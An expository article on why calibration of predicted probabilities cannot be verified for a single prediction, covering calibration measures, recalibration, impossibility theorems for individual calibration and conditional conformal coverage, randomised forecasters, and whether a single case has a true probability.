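# Why calibration cannot be checked for a single prediction, and what this means for explanations of single predictions

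## What does it mean for a predicted probability to be calibrated?

Predicted probabilities are calibrated when they match how often the outcome occurs among cases that received the same prediction. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days with a forecast of 70%, on about 20% of the days with a forecast of 20%, and so on for every number the forecaster uses. The same standard applies to machine-learning models that estimate the chance that a patient is ill, that a borrower will default or that a photograph shows a dog. Calibration describes a collection of cases, but a patient or a loan applicant receives a single number, sometimes with an explanation that traces it to particular features of the case. It is not obvious how much calibration across the collection supports that number or its explanation.

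The idea of calibration comes from meteorology. As Höltgen and Williamson (2023) recount in *On the Richness of Calibration*, meteorologists did most of the research on probability forecasts until well into the 1970s. Forecasters chose from a short scale, such as multiples of 10%. Their evaluators had the forecasts and the weather records but not the information behind each forecast, so the obvious way to compare the two was to group the days by forecast. Meteorologists often called this property "reliability" or "validity"; statisticians who later took up the topic seem to have introduced the name "calibration". Evaluators still usually group by prediction, even when they also have the inputs, but Höltgen and Williamson argue that this is only one of many possible groupings.

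### The definition

Let X stand for the input, meaning everything the model receives about a case, and let Y stand for the outcome, which is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. A probabilistic classifier is a function f that turns each input x into a number f(x) between 0 and 1, the predicted probability that Y = 1. The classifier is calibrated if, for every value p that it produces,

P(Y = 1 | f(X) = p) = p.

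The vertical bar means "given that", so the left-hand side is the frequency of the outcome among all cases with the prediction p. The condition is on the prediction f(X), not the input X, so two patients who have nothing in common except a score of 0.7 count towards the same frequency.

The probability of the outcome given the complete input, P(Y = 1 | X = x), is a different quantity, called the true conditional probability. P(Y = 1 | f(X) = p) is the mean of P(Y = 1 | X = x) over all the inputs x to which the model gives p. The medical paper *Criteria for evaluating risk prediction of multiple outcomes* makes the same distinction between the risk among people with the same predictors and the risk among people with the same prediction. Authors often confuse the two. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) collects passages from the machine-learning literature, some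 of which wrongly define calibration as if a calibrated classifier produced true conditional probabilities.

When a classifier chooses among more than two classes, calibration can be defined in several ways. The strictest definition requires that, among cases given the same list of class probabilities, each class occurs as often as the list predicts. The most common definition in deep learning covers only the class the model ranks highest. Among the cases where the model gives its top class a probability of 80%, that class should be correct 80% of the time.

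### Measuring the gap

A reliability diagram plots the predicted probability on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency on the vertical axis. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Points below it mean that the outcome occurs less often than predicted (overconfidence), and points above it mean that it occurs more often. Most models produce continuous values, so hardly any two cases share exactly the same prediction, and the analyst has to group the predictions into bins, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2.

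Expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the diagram into one number. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) made it popular in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. For n cases in M bins of equal width,

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × |observed frequency in bin m − average prediction in bin m|,

where nₘ is the number of cases in bin m. Suppose 600 of 1,000 cases fall in a bin with an average prediction of 0.9 and a frequency of 0.8, and the other 400 in a bin with an average prediction of 0.3 and a frequency of 0.35. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

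The choice of bins affects the answer. Too-high and too-low predictions cancel inside a bin, so that, as Popordanoska, Gruber and colleagues (2023) point out in *Consistent and Asymptotically Unbiased Estimation of Proper Calibration Errors*, a fixed set of bins gives a lower bound on the calibration error. They study a family of measures that do not have bins in their definition, among them one that uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

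CE_KL(f) = E[KL(P(Y | f(X)) || f(X))].

For a yes-or-no outcome with prediction p and actual frequency q, the divergence is q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)). It is zero when p equals q and grows without limit as p approaches 0 or 1 if q is fixed at a different value. If the frequency is 0.7, a prediction of 0.9 gives a divergence of 0.15 (with natural logarithms) and a prediction of 0.99 gives 0.78, although the difference between p and q rises only from 0.2 to 0.29.

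Most classifiers are trained by minimising cross-entropy, the average negative log of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. Its expected value is exactly the sum of CE_KL and the refinement error, which is the uncertainty about Y that remains once the prediction is known. Because of this close tie to training, Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025) chose CE_KL to link calibration to explanations in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*.

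ECE and CE_KL average twice. The first average, P(Y | f(X)), is over all inputs that share a prediction, and the second is over the predictions. An error on one input can disappear in the first average, before P(Y | f(X)) is compared with the prediction.

### Two clinics and one number

Suppose a model predicts a 0.7 probability of illness for each of 200 patients, 100 at clinic A and 100 at clinic B. At clinic A, 90 patients turn out to be ill, and at clinic B, 50 do. We treat these frequencies as exact to leave sampling error aside. Altogether, 140 of the 200 patients (70%) are ill, so the point on the reliability diagram lies on the diagonal, and both ECE and CE_KL are zero. Yet the prediction is 0.2 too low for clinic A's patients as a group and 0.2 too high for clinic B's.

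The clinic figures also don't determine any particular patient's chance of illness. The 90% at clinic A might describe 100 people who each had a 90% chance of illness, or 90 who were certain to be ill and 10 who were certain not to be. Perez-Lebel and colleagues describe a calibrated cancer model that gives 0.6 to two subgroups of patients, one in which everyone has cancer and another in which 20% do. *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) gives the example of a calibrated predictor that may assign heads a 50% probability either because the coin is fair or because the predictor cannot distinguish two coins with opposite biases.

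If the 200 patients are the whole population, the model is also an example of a well-known degenerate case, the predictor that always gives the base rate. If 70% of all patients are ill, a model that gives everybody 0.7 is perfectly calibrated, because its only prediction matches the frequency. A patient learns nothing about herself from it beyond what the clinics' annual statistics show. According to ICLR Blogposts' *What (and What Not) are Calibrated Probabilities Actually Useful for?*, the example already appeared in the early literature, around the 1980s. Gneiting and Resin (2021), in *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation*, describe such a forecast as ideal relative to no information at all.

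The base-rate predictor lacks discrimination, the ability to give different numbers to cases with different chances. The Brier score, the average squared difference between prediction and outcome, reflects both calibration and discrimination. Gneiting and Resin write such scores as miscalibration minus discrimination plus the uncertainty of the outcome. For the model that gives everyone 0.7, the score is 0 − 0 + 0.21 = 0.21. A second model that gives 0.9 at clinic A and 0.5 at clinic B is also calibrated, and scores 0 − 0.04 + 0.21 = 0.17, where lower is better. The difference of 0.04 is the square of 0.2, the gap between the first model's prediction and the true rate at each clinic. Perez-Lebel and colleagues study this kind of loss as "grouping loss", the spread of true conditional probabilities among cases with the same prediction. Splitting the cases by clinic shows that the grouping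 loss is at least 0.04 here, and any variation in true probability among patients within a clinic would add to it.

### Recalibration

Recalibration adjusts a trained model's probabilities afterwards, using labelled data on which the model was not trained. The analyst leaves the model as it is and fits a function g that maps each old probability to a new one. The best-known method is temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues proposed for neural networks. Such a network first computes a raw score zₖ for each class k and then turns the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every score by one fitted number T before that step:

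probability of class k = exp(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

A T above 1 moves the probabilities closer together, and a T below 1 moves them further apart. With two classes and T = 2, for example, a probability of 0.9 becomes 0.75. The analyst picks the T that gives the lowest cross-entropy on the held-out data. The order of the scores stays the same, so the model's choice of class and its accuracy do not change.

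In the 2017 experiments, this one number cut the ECE of a 110-layer network from 16.5% to 1.3% on a standard set of images in 100 classes. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) reports that models which pass once over a very large training set are often well calibrated without any correction, but tend to lose this property when developers fine-tune them for a particular task. Temperature scaling is also no longer the best available method. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) compares dozens of recalibration methods on nearly 2,000 pairs of models and datasets. A carefully regularised method with many more parameters performed best on tasks with several classes, while less well regularised methods of the same size barely improved on the single temperature. Methods that sort predictions into bins did well on ECE but often made the predictions worse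 by the Brier score, which is a reason not to rely on ECE alone. As an extreme case, *CalArena* points out that the easiest way to calibrate any classifier is to replace all its predictions with the base rate.

No method of this kind can fix the two-clinic model. The function g has only the number 0.7 as input, so it must return the same number for all 200 patients, and 0.7 is already the best single number for them.

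### What calibrated probabilities are good for

*Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships* (Derr, Finocchiaro and Williamson, 2025) sorts the many notions of calibration by two main purposes. One is to give users forecasts that match what happens, and the other is to let users correctly estimate the losses they will incur by relying on the forecasts. For yes-or-no outcomes, both purposes lead to the same definition, given suitable choices of what to forecast and which losses to count.

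The most practical use of calibration is to estimate losses. ICLR Blogposts takes an image classifier whose confidence is 0.6 on half the images and 0.4 on the other half. If those confidences are calibrated, its owner can infer an overall accuracy of 50% without labelling any new images. A bank can likewise work out the expected profit of a lending rule before any borrower has defaulted. But a confidence of 0.5 on every image would be just as calibrated and would give the same correct estimate, and so would 0.8 on one half and 0.2 on the other. The three differ when someone has to act on single images. If a human reviewer takes over every image with a confidence below 0.5, the classifier is right on 60% of the images it keeps when the confidences are 0.6 and 0.4, and on 80% when they are 0.8 and 0.2. A constant 0.5 gives no basis for choosing which images to hand over.

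Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025) proved in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* that, for a choice between two actions, comparing the recalibrated probability with the right threshold gives the highest expected utility of any rule that uses only the model's score. A rule that also uses other information can do better. Suppose a treatment is worth its side effects only for patients whose chance of illness exceeds 0.6. The best rule based on the score alone is to treat all 200 patients, but the best rule based on both the score and the clinic is to treat only those at clinic A.

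A doctor at clinic B knows where she works, so she may have information that a prediction leaves out. In a blog post on calibration and decision-making, Jessica Hullman (2024) objects on these grounds to the claim that calibration is all a decision-maker needs. She argues that the claim assumes the decision-maker has no information beyond the prediction, whereas institutions often keep a human expert in the process because the expert may know more. She adds that doctors must answer for individual decisions, and that several calibrated predictors can give the same person different numbers. In the clinic example, a patient at clinic B gets 0.7 from one calibrated model and 0.5 from the other, and calibration over the whole population gives no reason to prefer either figure.

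### A ladder of requirements

One response is to require more than agreement on average. *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting* (Zhao, Ma and Ermon, 2020) orders four requirements for numerical outcomes by strength. Their counterparts for yes-or-no outcomes are as follows, from weakest to strongest.

- Average calibration: P(Y = 1 | f(X) = p) = p over the whole population. This is the definition given above.
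- Group calibration: the same equation holds within each of a set of named groups, such as the patients of each clinic.
- Calibration in every large group: the calibration error stays below a small tolerance in every set of inputs that makes up at least a given share of the population, whether or not anyone has thought of naming it.
- Individual calibration: f(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x) for every input x.

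Each requirement implies the weaker ones. If the prediction is right for every input, it is right on average in any group. Calibration in every large group implies calibration in each named group that is large enough, up to the tolerance. Group calibration implies average calibration if each member of the population belongs to exactly one group.

The reverse implications do not hold. The model that gives all 200 patients 0.7 has average calibration but is miscalibrated at both clinics. The model that gives 0.9 and 0.5 has group calibration for the clinics, but if all 50 men and 40 of the 50 women at clinic A are ill, it is miscalibrated for both the men and the women there. A model can also be calibrated to within a small error in every large group and still be badly wrong about a few people. If its predictions are off by 0.5 for one patient in a thousand and correct for the rest, the patients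 with wrong predictions make up at most 1% of any group that contains a tenth of the population. They therefore add at most 0.005 to that group's calibration error.

Medical statisticians have their own hierarchy of calibration, with some different levels, which Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues set out in *A calibration hierarchy for risk models*. It starts lower, with "mean calibration", which requires only that the average predicted risk match the overall rate of the event. "Weak calibration" adds a check, by logistic regression, on whether the predictions are too extreme or not extreme enough overall. The next level, "moderate calibration", is the equation P(Y = 1 | f(X) = p) = p, as *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* notes. The highest level is "strong calibration", which takes the patient's own characteristics into account and, according to the hierarchy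 paper, "occurs only in utopia". Gneiting and Resin list it beside individual calibration.

Routine checks usually test calibration only within named groups. For instance, *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model* examines a model used across a large healthcare system, checking its calibration separately by race, gender, hospital facility, hospital type and payor type. Such a check would expose the two-clinic error because someone thought to list the facilities. Other methods measure a local calibration error among inputs similar to a given one. They don't need a list of groups, but they still average over similar inputs. Zhao and colleagues proved that, under general conditions, no finite dataset can confirm that an ordinary, non-random forecaster is individually calibrated.

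## Why can no finite data set confirm that one prediction is calibrated?

A data set usually contains each input only once, with one outcome. A patient with a predicted risk of 0.7 either falls ill or does not, and both outcomes are compatible with 0.7. *Local Matters* (2026), a paper on forecasting time series such as wind power, describes the same problem for prediction intervals. For any one history, the observed share of outcomes inside the interval can only be 0 or 1. More data would add other patients and other histories, each with only one outcome. Zhao and colleagues proved that no test can combine these single outcomes to determine, for every prediction, whether it is calibrated.

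### The theorem

Their theorem concerns numerical outcomes, such as blood pressure. For each input x, the forecaster h gives a whole probability distribution, and h[x](y) stands for the predicted probability that the outcome is at most y. If h[x](120) = 0.3, then 120 is at the 30th percentile of the forecast. When the forecast is right for x, the outcome falls below the 30th percentile 30% of the time, below the 80th percentile 80% of the time, and so on. The number h[x](Y) is then uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Zhao and colleagues measure the individual calibration error at x by the distance from this ideal:

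err(x) = ∫₀¹ |F(r) − r| dr,

where F(r) is the probability that h[x](Y) is at most r. This is the 1-Wasserstein distance between the actual distribution of h[x](Y) and the uniform one.

A test is any rule that takes a data set and a forecaster and returns "yes" (individually calibrated) or "no". The cases are independent draws from one population, and the theorem has three further premises:

- No single input has positive probability, so no input occurs twice in a sample.
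- The forecaster is deterministic, which means that it always gives the same forecast for the same input.
- P(Y|x) may change with x in any way at all, however abruptly.

Suppose the test returns "yes" with probability above zero on data from one population. Then there is another population, with the same distribution of inputs, in which the test returns "yes" at least as often even though err(x) is at least 1/4 for every input. So if a test passes a perfect forecaster 95% of the time, then in some other population it will pass, at least as often, a forecaster that is wrong about everyone. Only a test that never returns "yes" avoids this problem.

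Therefore, no learning algorithm can guarantee that the deterministic forecaster it produces is individually calibrated, because that guarantee would amount to a test that the theorem shows is impossible.

### The proof

We can construct a new population from the one in which the test passes h with probability κ. For each input x, we draw one outcome g(x) from P(Y|x). In the new population, each input is as common as before, but every case with input x has the outcome g(x).

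To sample from the original population, we pick inputs and then draw an outcome for each, whereas in the new population we look up outcomes that were drawn beforehand. Since no input occurs twice, every outcome in either sample is a single draw from P(Y|x), whether it was drawn before or after we picked the inputs. Averaged over all possible choices of g, the two procedures therefore produce the same data sets with the same probabilities.

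The test's chance of returning "yes" in the new population, averaged over all choices of g, is therefore also κ, so at least one g must give a chance of κ or more. That g defines the population in the theorem.

In this population the outcome at x never varies, so h[x](Y) is always the same number c. F(r) is 0 for r below c and 1 from c upwards. The area between F(r) and the diagonal consists of two triangles, one with sides of length c and one with sides of length 1 − c:

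err(x) = c²/2 + (1 − c)²/2.

The error is smallest at c = 1/2, where it equals 1/4. It stays that large even if the forecast's median falls exactly on the outcome every time, because the forecast spreads its probability over a range and the outcome has no spread. At c = 0 or c = 1 the error is 1/2. Zhao and colleagues add that the result does not depend on strict determinism, because outcomes with a small enough spread would also work.

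### Yes-or-no outcomes

Zhao and colleagues leave classification to future work, but replacing chances with fixed outcomes works there too. In an equal-chance population, every patient has a 70% chance of illness, so a model that gives everyone 0.7 is individually calibrated. In a fixed-outcome population, 70% of patients are certain to fall ill and 30% are certain to stay healthy, scattered among the possible medical records without any pattern. A sample of 10,000 different patients from either population looks like 10,000 records labelled by tossing a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, so no calculation on the sample can show which population it came from. Yet in the fixed-outcome population, the prediction of 0.7 is 0.3 too low for the patients who will fall ill and 0.7 too high for the others, which gives an average absolute error of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42.

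Less extreme mixtures are just as hard to detect. Half of the patients might have a 90% chance and the other half a 50% chance, as at the two clinics, but with nothing in the data, such as a clinic label, to tell the two groups apart.

Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, worked out how much precision this costs. Suppose a method gives each new patient a confidence interval for P(Y = 1|x), and that in every possible population (without repeated inputs or any other restriction) at least 90% of these intervals contain the true value. In the equal-chance population, the average length of such an interval must be at least

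1 − 0.1/(2 × 0.3) = 0.83,

where 0.1 is the permitted rate of failure and 0.3 is the distance from 0.7 to the nearer end of the scale. The sample size does not appear in the formula. By comparison, an ordinary 90% confidence interval for the overall rate of illness, computed from 10,000 patients, has a length of about 0.015. The overall rate is easy to estimate and the individual chances are not, even when every individual chance happens to equal the overall rate. The intervals have to be long because they must also work in the fixed-outcome population, where the true values are 0 and 1. Barber proved that any such interval must contain the patient's actual label, 0 or 1, at least 90% of the time.

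The bound is much lower when the outcome is nearly certain. If everyone has a 5% chance of illness, the bound is 0.25, and it approaches zero as the chance does. So the impossibility has an exception for yes-or-no outcomes that the input almost determines. The average distance between prediction and label, |f(X) − Y|, is easy to estimate, and it is never smaller than the average distance between prediction and true conditional probability. If a classifier always gives one of two classes a probability of 0.99 and is right 99% of the time, its average distance from the labels is about 0.02, so its average distance from the true probabilities is at most about 0.02. For the model that gives everyone 0.7, the same calculation gives an upper limit of 0.42, which is the actual average error in the population where each person's outcome is fixed.

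### Refuting and confirming

Data can show that some individual predictions are wrong. At clinic A, 90 of 100 patients with a prediction of 0.7 were ill. If each patient's true chance had been 0.7, fewer than two in a million such samples would have 90 or more ill patients. Some of those patients must have had a chance above 0.7, but the frequency does not show which ones. If the true rate for such patients at the clinic is 90%, their predictions are off by at least 0.2 on average.

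A group can pass the check even when the individual predictions in it are wrong, because errors can cancel, as they do across the two clinics. For the model that gives everyone 0.7 in a population with a 70% rate of illness, the average individual error is between 0 and 0.42. Finding a miscalibrated subgroup raises the lower limit, but passing more checks never reduces the upper limit.

Zhao and colleagues proved a similar result for calibration in every large group, so checking more groups does not remove the difficulty. In the population with permanent outcomes, the inputs fall into two sets, those with outcomes above the predicted median and those with outcomes below it. One of these sets contains at least half of the population, and because its outcomes are all on the same side of the median, its calibration error is at least 1/8 (the area under the diagonal from 0 to 1/2). In the yes-or-no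 example, the patients who are certain to fall ill make up 70% of the population and have an illness rate of 100%, but nobody could have listed them in advance. An analyst can check calibration in a list of named groups, given enough cases in each, but no test can confirm that there is no large miscalibrated group.

Even average calibration is easier to refute than to confirm. *T-Cal* (2022), which develops a statistical test for miscalibration, treats a negative result only as a lack of significant evidence of miscalibration, and suggests testing other forms of calibration or collecting more data. For models with continuous predictions, refuting calibration also requires assuming that the gap between frequency and prediction does not change too abruptly as the prediction changes. Analysts cannot detect miscalibration reliably if they assume only that this gap is continuous, because it may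 switch between positive and negative too quickly for a given sample to show.

### The same limit for prediction sets

Statisticians had already met this problem in work on prediction sets. A prediction set is a range of values, or a list of labels, that should contain the outcome with a stated probability, such as 95%. Conformal prediction constructs these sets with almost no assumptions about the population. In the "split" version, the analyst fits a model on half of the data, measures the size of its errors on the other half, and finds the size q that about 95% of those errors do not exceed. The set for a new case contains every value within q of the prediction. The new case's error is equally likely to have any rank among the measured errors, so the set contains the outcome at least 95% of the time.

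In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) imagine a doctor who gives each patient a range for how much a drug will lower their blood pressure. The ranges could be right for 95% of all patients but wrong for everyone under 25, because the 95% is an average over all patients. Patients would rather have a range with a 95% chance of being right given their own age, family history and symptoms.

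Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, built on a lemma by Lei and Wasserman to show how uninformative prediction sets can become when a method guarantees 95% coverage at almost every input in every population. For numerical outcomes, the method's prediction set has infinite length at least 95% of the time at almost every input whose own probability is zero. For classification, each possible label must be in the set at least 95% of the time. With two labels, such as "ill" and "healthy", at least 90% of the sets therefore contain both.

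More recent work has extended the result. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) lists similar impossibility proofs for the mean and the median of the outcome at a given input. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) rederives the limit by rewriting coverage at each input as average coverage over a different class of distributions. It then uses the theory of hypothesis testing to show how short the prediction sets can be.

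Barber and colleagues asked whether a weaker requirement would help, namely 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of the population. A crude way to meet it is to aim for 99.5% coverage overall. At most 0.5% of all cases then fall outside their prediction sets. Even if all of these cases belong to one group that makes up a tenth of the population, they are at most 5% of that group. This makes the sets much wider, and Barber and colleagues proved that no method that meets the requirement can produce substantially narrower ones.

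There is, however, a better method for collections of groups that are not too rich. Richness is measured by the VC dimension, which is the largest number of points from which the groups can pick out every possible subset. For all balls in a space of d features, the VC dimension is d + 1. If the dimension is above roughly twice the number of data points, the crude method is again about as good as any. If it is small relative to the amount of data in each group, a modified form of conformal prediction works well. This method gives each patient the widest range required by any sufficiently large group containing that patient. Coverage averaged over patients similar to a given one is therefore attainable, as long as there are enough of them.

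### What later methods guarantee

Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, found a way to set the strength of the guarantee anywhere between the overall average and the single input. Let 1{Y ∈ C(X)} be 1 if the set C(X) contains the outcome and 0 if not. Exact 95% coverage at almost every input is equivalent to

E[w(X) × (1{Y ∈ C(X)} − 0.95)] = 0 for every weighting function w.

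Giving everybody a weight of 1 produces ordinary average coverage, while giving patients at clinic A a weight of 1 and all others a weight of 0 produces coverage at clinic A. No method can satisfy the equation for every w, so the analyst chooses a smaller class of weightings and gets a guarantee for that class.

With a finite list of groups, which may overlap, coverage in each group is at least the target. If the score that measures prediction errors is continuous, coverage exceeds the target by at most

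(number of groups) / ((n + 1) × share of the population in the group).

With 20 groups, 10,000 calibration cases and a group that contains 10% of the population, the excess is at most 0.02. The method uses the calibration cases and a provisional value for the new case to fit a threshold that varies with x. If the class of weightings has more free parameters than there are calibration cases, the fit passes through every point and the prediction set becomes the whole number line, the same useless answer as in Vovk's theorem.

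For richer classes, Gibbs and colleagues add a penalty that keeps the fit smooth, and estimate how far coverage will then deviate from the target. They tested the method on violent crime data from different communities, with a 90% target. Ordinary split conformal prediction reached 90% only on average across all communities. The new method also reached it when they weighted communities by the percentage of Black, white, Hispanic or Asian residents. It had no exact guarantee for age and income, but its estimates put coverage below 90% in older communities and above 90% in those with high median incomes.

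*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) reports that the method with the stronger guarantee produced sets significantly larger than optimal in practice. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) still describes the weighted equation, like guarantees for groups or for each label, as only a partial way around the impossibility.

Other researchers have worked on better ways to find failures. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) provides software and new measures for detecting inputs where coverage departs from the target. *Conformal Prediction Assessment* (2026) trains a model to estimate coverage at each input, and acknowledges that in general this may be no easier than learning the full distribution of Y given x. The estimates closely followed the true coverage in one simulation with 200 features,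 but coverage there varied mainly with one feature, and a simple smoothing curve along that feature was enough. Without some such regularity, there would be no basis for estimating coverage at a single input.

### How much depends on the premises

The premise that inputs never repeat fails for very simple data. Five yes-or-no questions allow only 32 different inputs, and a large hospital would see each of them many times. Vovk points out that a method could then ignore all patients except those with the same answers. But the exception soon disappears as the number of questions grows. Thirty of them allow more than a billion combinations. If all were equally likely, there would be about a 95% chance that 10,000 patients had 10,000 different records, and the proof would go through almost unchanged. (What repeated observation of the same case could reveal is a separate matter, which depends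 on what the probability of a single case means.)

A more common objection is that the fixed-outcome population is absurd. Nobody expects one patient to be certain to fall ill and another, with almost the same blood pressure, to be certain to stay healthy, in a pattern that follows no rule. This belief is reasonable, but it adds the assumption that P(Y|x) changes gradually with x. Under that assumption, patients with similar records provide information about each other, so an analyst can estimate P(Y|x) for a single x.

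The assumption becomes less useful as the number of features grows. Barber gives the standard rates for estimating P(Y = 1|x) from n cases with d features by averaging over nearest neighbours. If the probability changes by at most a fixed amount per unit of distance, the error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/(2+d)). Halving the error then takes 2^(2+d) times as much data, which is 32 times as much for three features and more than four million times as much for 20. Stronger assumptions about the population reduce the amount of data needed. If the function is smoother, the rate becomes n^(−2/(4+d)), and halving the error with 20 features takes 4,096 times as much data. If the data lie close to a surface with fewer dimensions, that smaller number can replace d. If a simple formula such as logistic regression is exactly right, four times as much data is enough whatever the number of features.

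The data cannot establish the smoothness assumption either, because making each outcome permanent turns any smooth population into a jagged one that yields the same samples. Barber cites a 1997 theorem by Low showing that an analyst who allows for a fairly rough function cannot get shorter confidence intervals at a given point if the true function turns out to be smooth. *Random Forest Calibration* (2025) describes individual calibration, which it calls "instance-wise" calibration, as very difficult to achieve for statistical reasons.

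### Randomised forecasters

Zhao and colleagues drop the assumption that the forecaster is deterministic. Randomness had already helped with a different calibration problem. Oakes proved in 1985 that no deterministic rule can be calibrated on every possible sequence of yes-or-no events, as V'yugin (2008) recounts in *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting*. For any such rule, there is a sequence in which each event occurs exactly when its forecast is below 0.5, so forecasts below 0.5 are always too low and the rest are always too high. Foster and Vohra later showed that a forecaster can avoid this failure by drawing each forecast at random. But V'yugin found that if the possible forecasts are at least Δ apart, some sequence still forces a calibration error of at least Δ/4.

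These results concern calibration on average over a long sequence. Zhao and colleagues use randomness to achieve calibration for individual inputs. Their forecaster draws a number r uniformly between 0 and 1 and gives a distribution h[x, r] that depends on both x and r, so a patient who came back with the same record would receive a different forecast. Individual calibration still requires the outcome's percentile to be uniformly distributed for each x, but the draws of r now contribute to that distribution. Even if the outcome at x is always the same, its percentile can vary from 0 to 1 because the forecast changes with r.

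This makes a checkable condition possible. For an observed case (x, y), the forecaster should satisfy

h[x, r](y) = r for every r between 0 and 1.

The forecast should put the actual outcome at its 30th percentile when r is 0.3 and at its 80th when r is 0.8. One outcome per input is enough to check this. The analyst draws an r for each case in a new data set and counts how often h[x, r](y) differs from r by more than a chosen tolerance. With 10,000 cases, the analyst can be 95% confident that the true share of violations is at most 0.012 above the observed share.

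If the condition holds exactly, so does individual calibration, and Zhao and colleagues also proved an approximate version. For example, if the difference exceeds 0.05 in at most 1% of cases, then at most 9.5% of inputs have an individual calibration error above 0.15. This guarantee comes from finite data, and no deterministic forecaster can have one like it. The guarantee limits the share of inputs with a large error but does not identify them, so a particular patient may still be among the 9.5%.

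The condition is sufficient but not necessary. A deterministic forecaster that gave the true distribution for every patient would fail the check, because its forecasts do not vary with r. A useless forecaster that ignores the patient completely can pass to any desired accuracy by forecasting a normal distribution with an enormous standard deviation, shifted so that a fraction r of it lies below zero. Any realistic outcome is close to zero on that scale, so its percentile is very nearly r.

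Zhao and colleagues therefore also ask for sharpness, meaning a forecast concentrated around the outcome. The two aims conflict when outcomes are noisy. For a given r, the forecast must put every likely outcome at about the same percentile, so it has to be much wider than the spread of the outcomes. If blood pressure typically varies by 10 units around its mean for patients with the same record, a normal forecast centred on that mean needs a standard deviation of about 80 to keep the shift in percentile within 0.05. The method works best, as Zhao and colleagues say, when the input almost determines the outcome and the uncertainty comes from the model's limitations. It is least suited to patients whose outcomes would remain uncertain even with a perfect model of the same inputs.

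They trained neural networks on a weighted sum of two objectives, one for the condition above and one for the usual likelihood, which rewards sharpness. The networks are not always individually calibrated after training, but the check can show whether they are. In the first experiment, the networks predicted crime rates from neighbourhood characteristics, using the same crime data that Gibbs and colleagues later used. More weight on the calibration objective almost always reduced the calibration error in the worst-calibrated fifth of the test data, and also in the worst group defined by one or two features, such as above-median income. The forecasts also became less sharp. Recalibrating the networks after training improved their average calibration but did little for the worst groups. With ordinary training, the worst groups included neighbourhoods with an above-median share of Black residents,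 and after recalibration they included neighbourhoods with an above-median share of immigrants.

The second experiment simulated a bank that approves a customer if the forecast gives at most a 25% probability that the customer's creditworthiness is below a threshold. Any unqualified customer it approves must therefore have a creditworthiness in the lowest quarter of their own forecast. Under average calibration, only a quarter of all customers do. This protects the bank if its applicants are a random sample. But if the only applicants are unqualified customers whom the bank would approve, it loses money on every one. Individual calibration would preserve the limit of one quarter whichever customers applied.

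In the simulation, the bank earned less from random applicants and more from applicants who exploited its errors when it used networks with more weight on individual calibration. The customers' creditworthiness was partly artificial because the original data recorded only whether people had fallen behind on their debts. Zhao and colleagues trained a classifier on this data and used its probabilities, plus a little noise, as the outcomes to predict. These outcomes are almost fully determined by the input, which is the most favourable case for the method.

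Averaging the forecasts over many draws of r would give a patient or a loan officer the single stable answer they might prefer, but it removes the calibration guarantee. If h[x, r](y) = r for every r, the averaged forecast puts the outcome at the average of r, which is 1/2. The outcome is then always at the median of the averaged forecast, and its percentile no longer varies with r. The individual calibration error rises from zero to 1/4, the same value as in the proof for deterministic forecasters.

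## Does a single case have a true probability, and could repeated observation reveal it?

The impossibility proof assumes that each patient has a definite chance of illness, and shows that nobody can verify it from data with one outcome per patient. Some authors doubt that such a chance even exists. *Local Calibration* (Luo, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2021) states that most data sets contain each sample only once, which makes it impossible "to estimate, or even define" the probability of an error on a single sample.

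Even if nobody can discover the true probability of a single case, it doesn't follow that the case has none. If someone tosses a coin once and then melts it down, nobody can find out whether it was fair, but it may still have been fair or biased. In a footnote to *On Individual Risk*, the statistician Philip Dawid (2014) gives two reasons why others should not judge a forecaster by how well the forecasts estimate "objective" individual risks. He says that nobody knows the values of those risks, and that "there are no such things!" The first reason is about evidence, but the second is a philosophical position and needs its own argument.

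### What the mathematics defines

If an input x has positive probability, its true conditional probability is a simple ratio:

P(Y = 1 | x) = P(X = x and Y = 1) / P(X = x).

In the theorem of Zhao and colleagues, no single input has positive probability, so the ratio that would define P(Y = 1 | x) is 0/0. Mathematicians then define P(Y = 1 | x) as a function that gives the right rate of illness for every group of inputs with positive probability. Changing this function at one x, or at a million, doesn't change any of those rates. The population therefore determines the function almost everywhere, but not its value for any particular patient, unless we add a requirement such as continuity. To that extent "or even define" is right, but the reason is that each input has zero probability, regardless of how often anyone has observed it.

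Even a well-defined P(Y = 1 | x) is the probability for a record x, which different people may share. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) describes two ways to understand such a number. The first is to treat the record as a type of patient, defined by a few facts such as age and the shape of a tumour. The number is then the share of patients of that type who have the outcome. This fails once the record includes a whole genome, because every patient is then a separate type. The second is to imagine that "Nature" chooses a probability for each individual and draws the outcome from it. But Nature might choose only zeros and ones, and we could not tell this from the outcomes.

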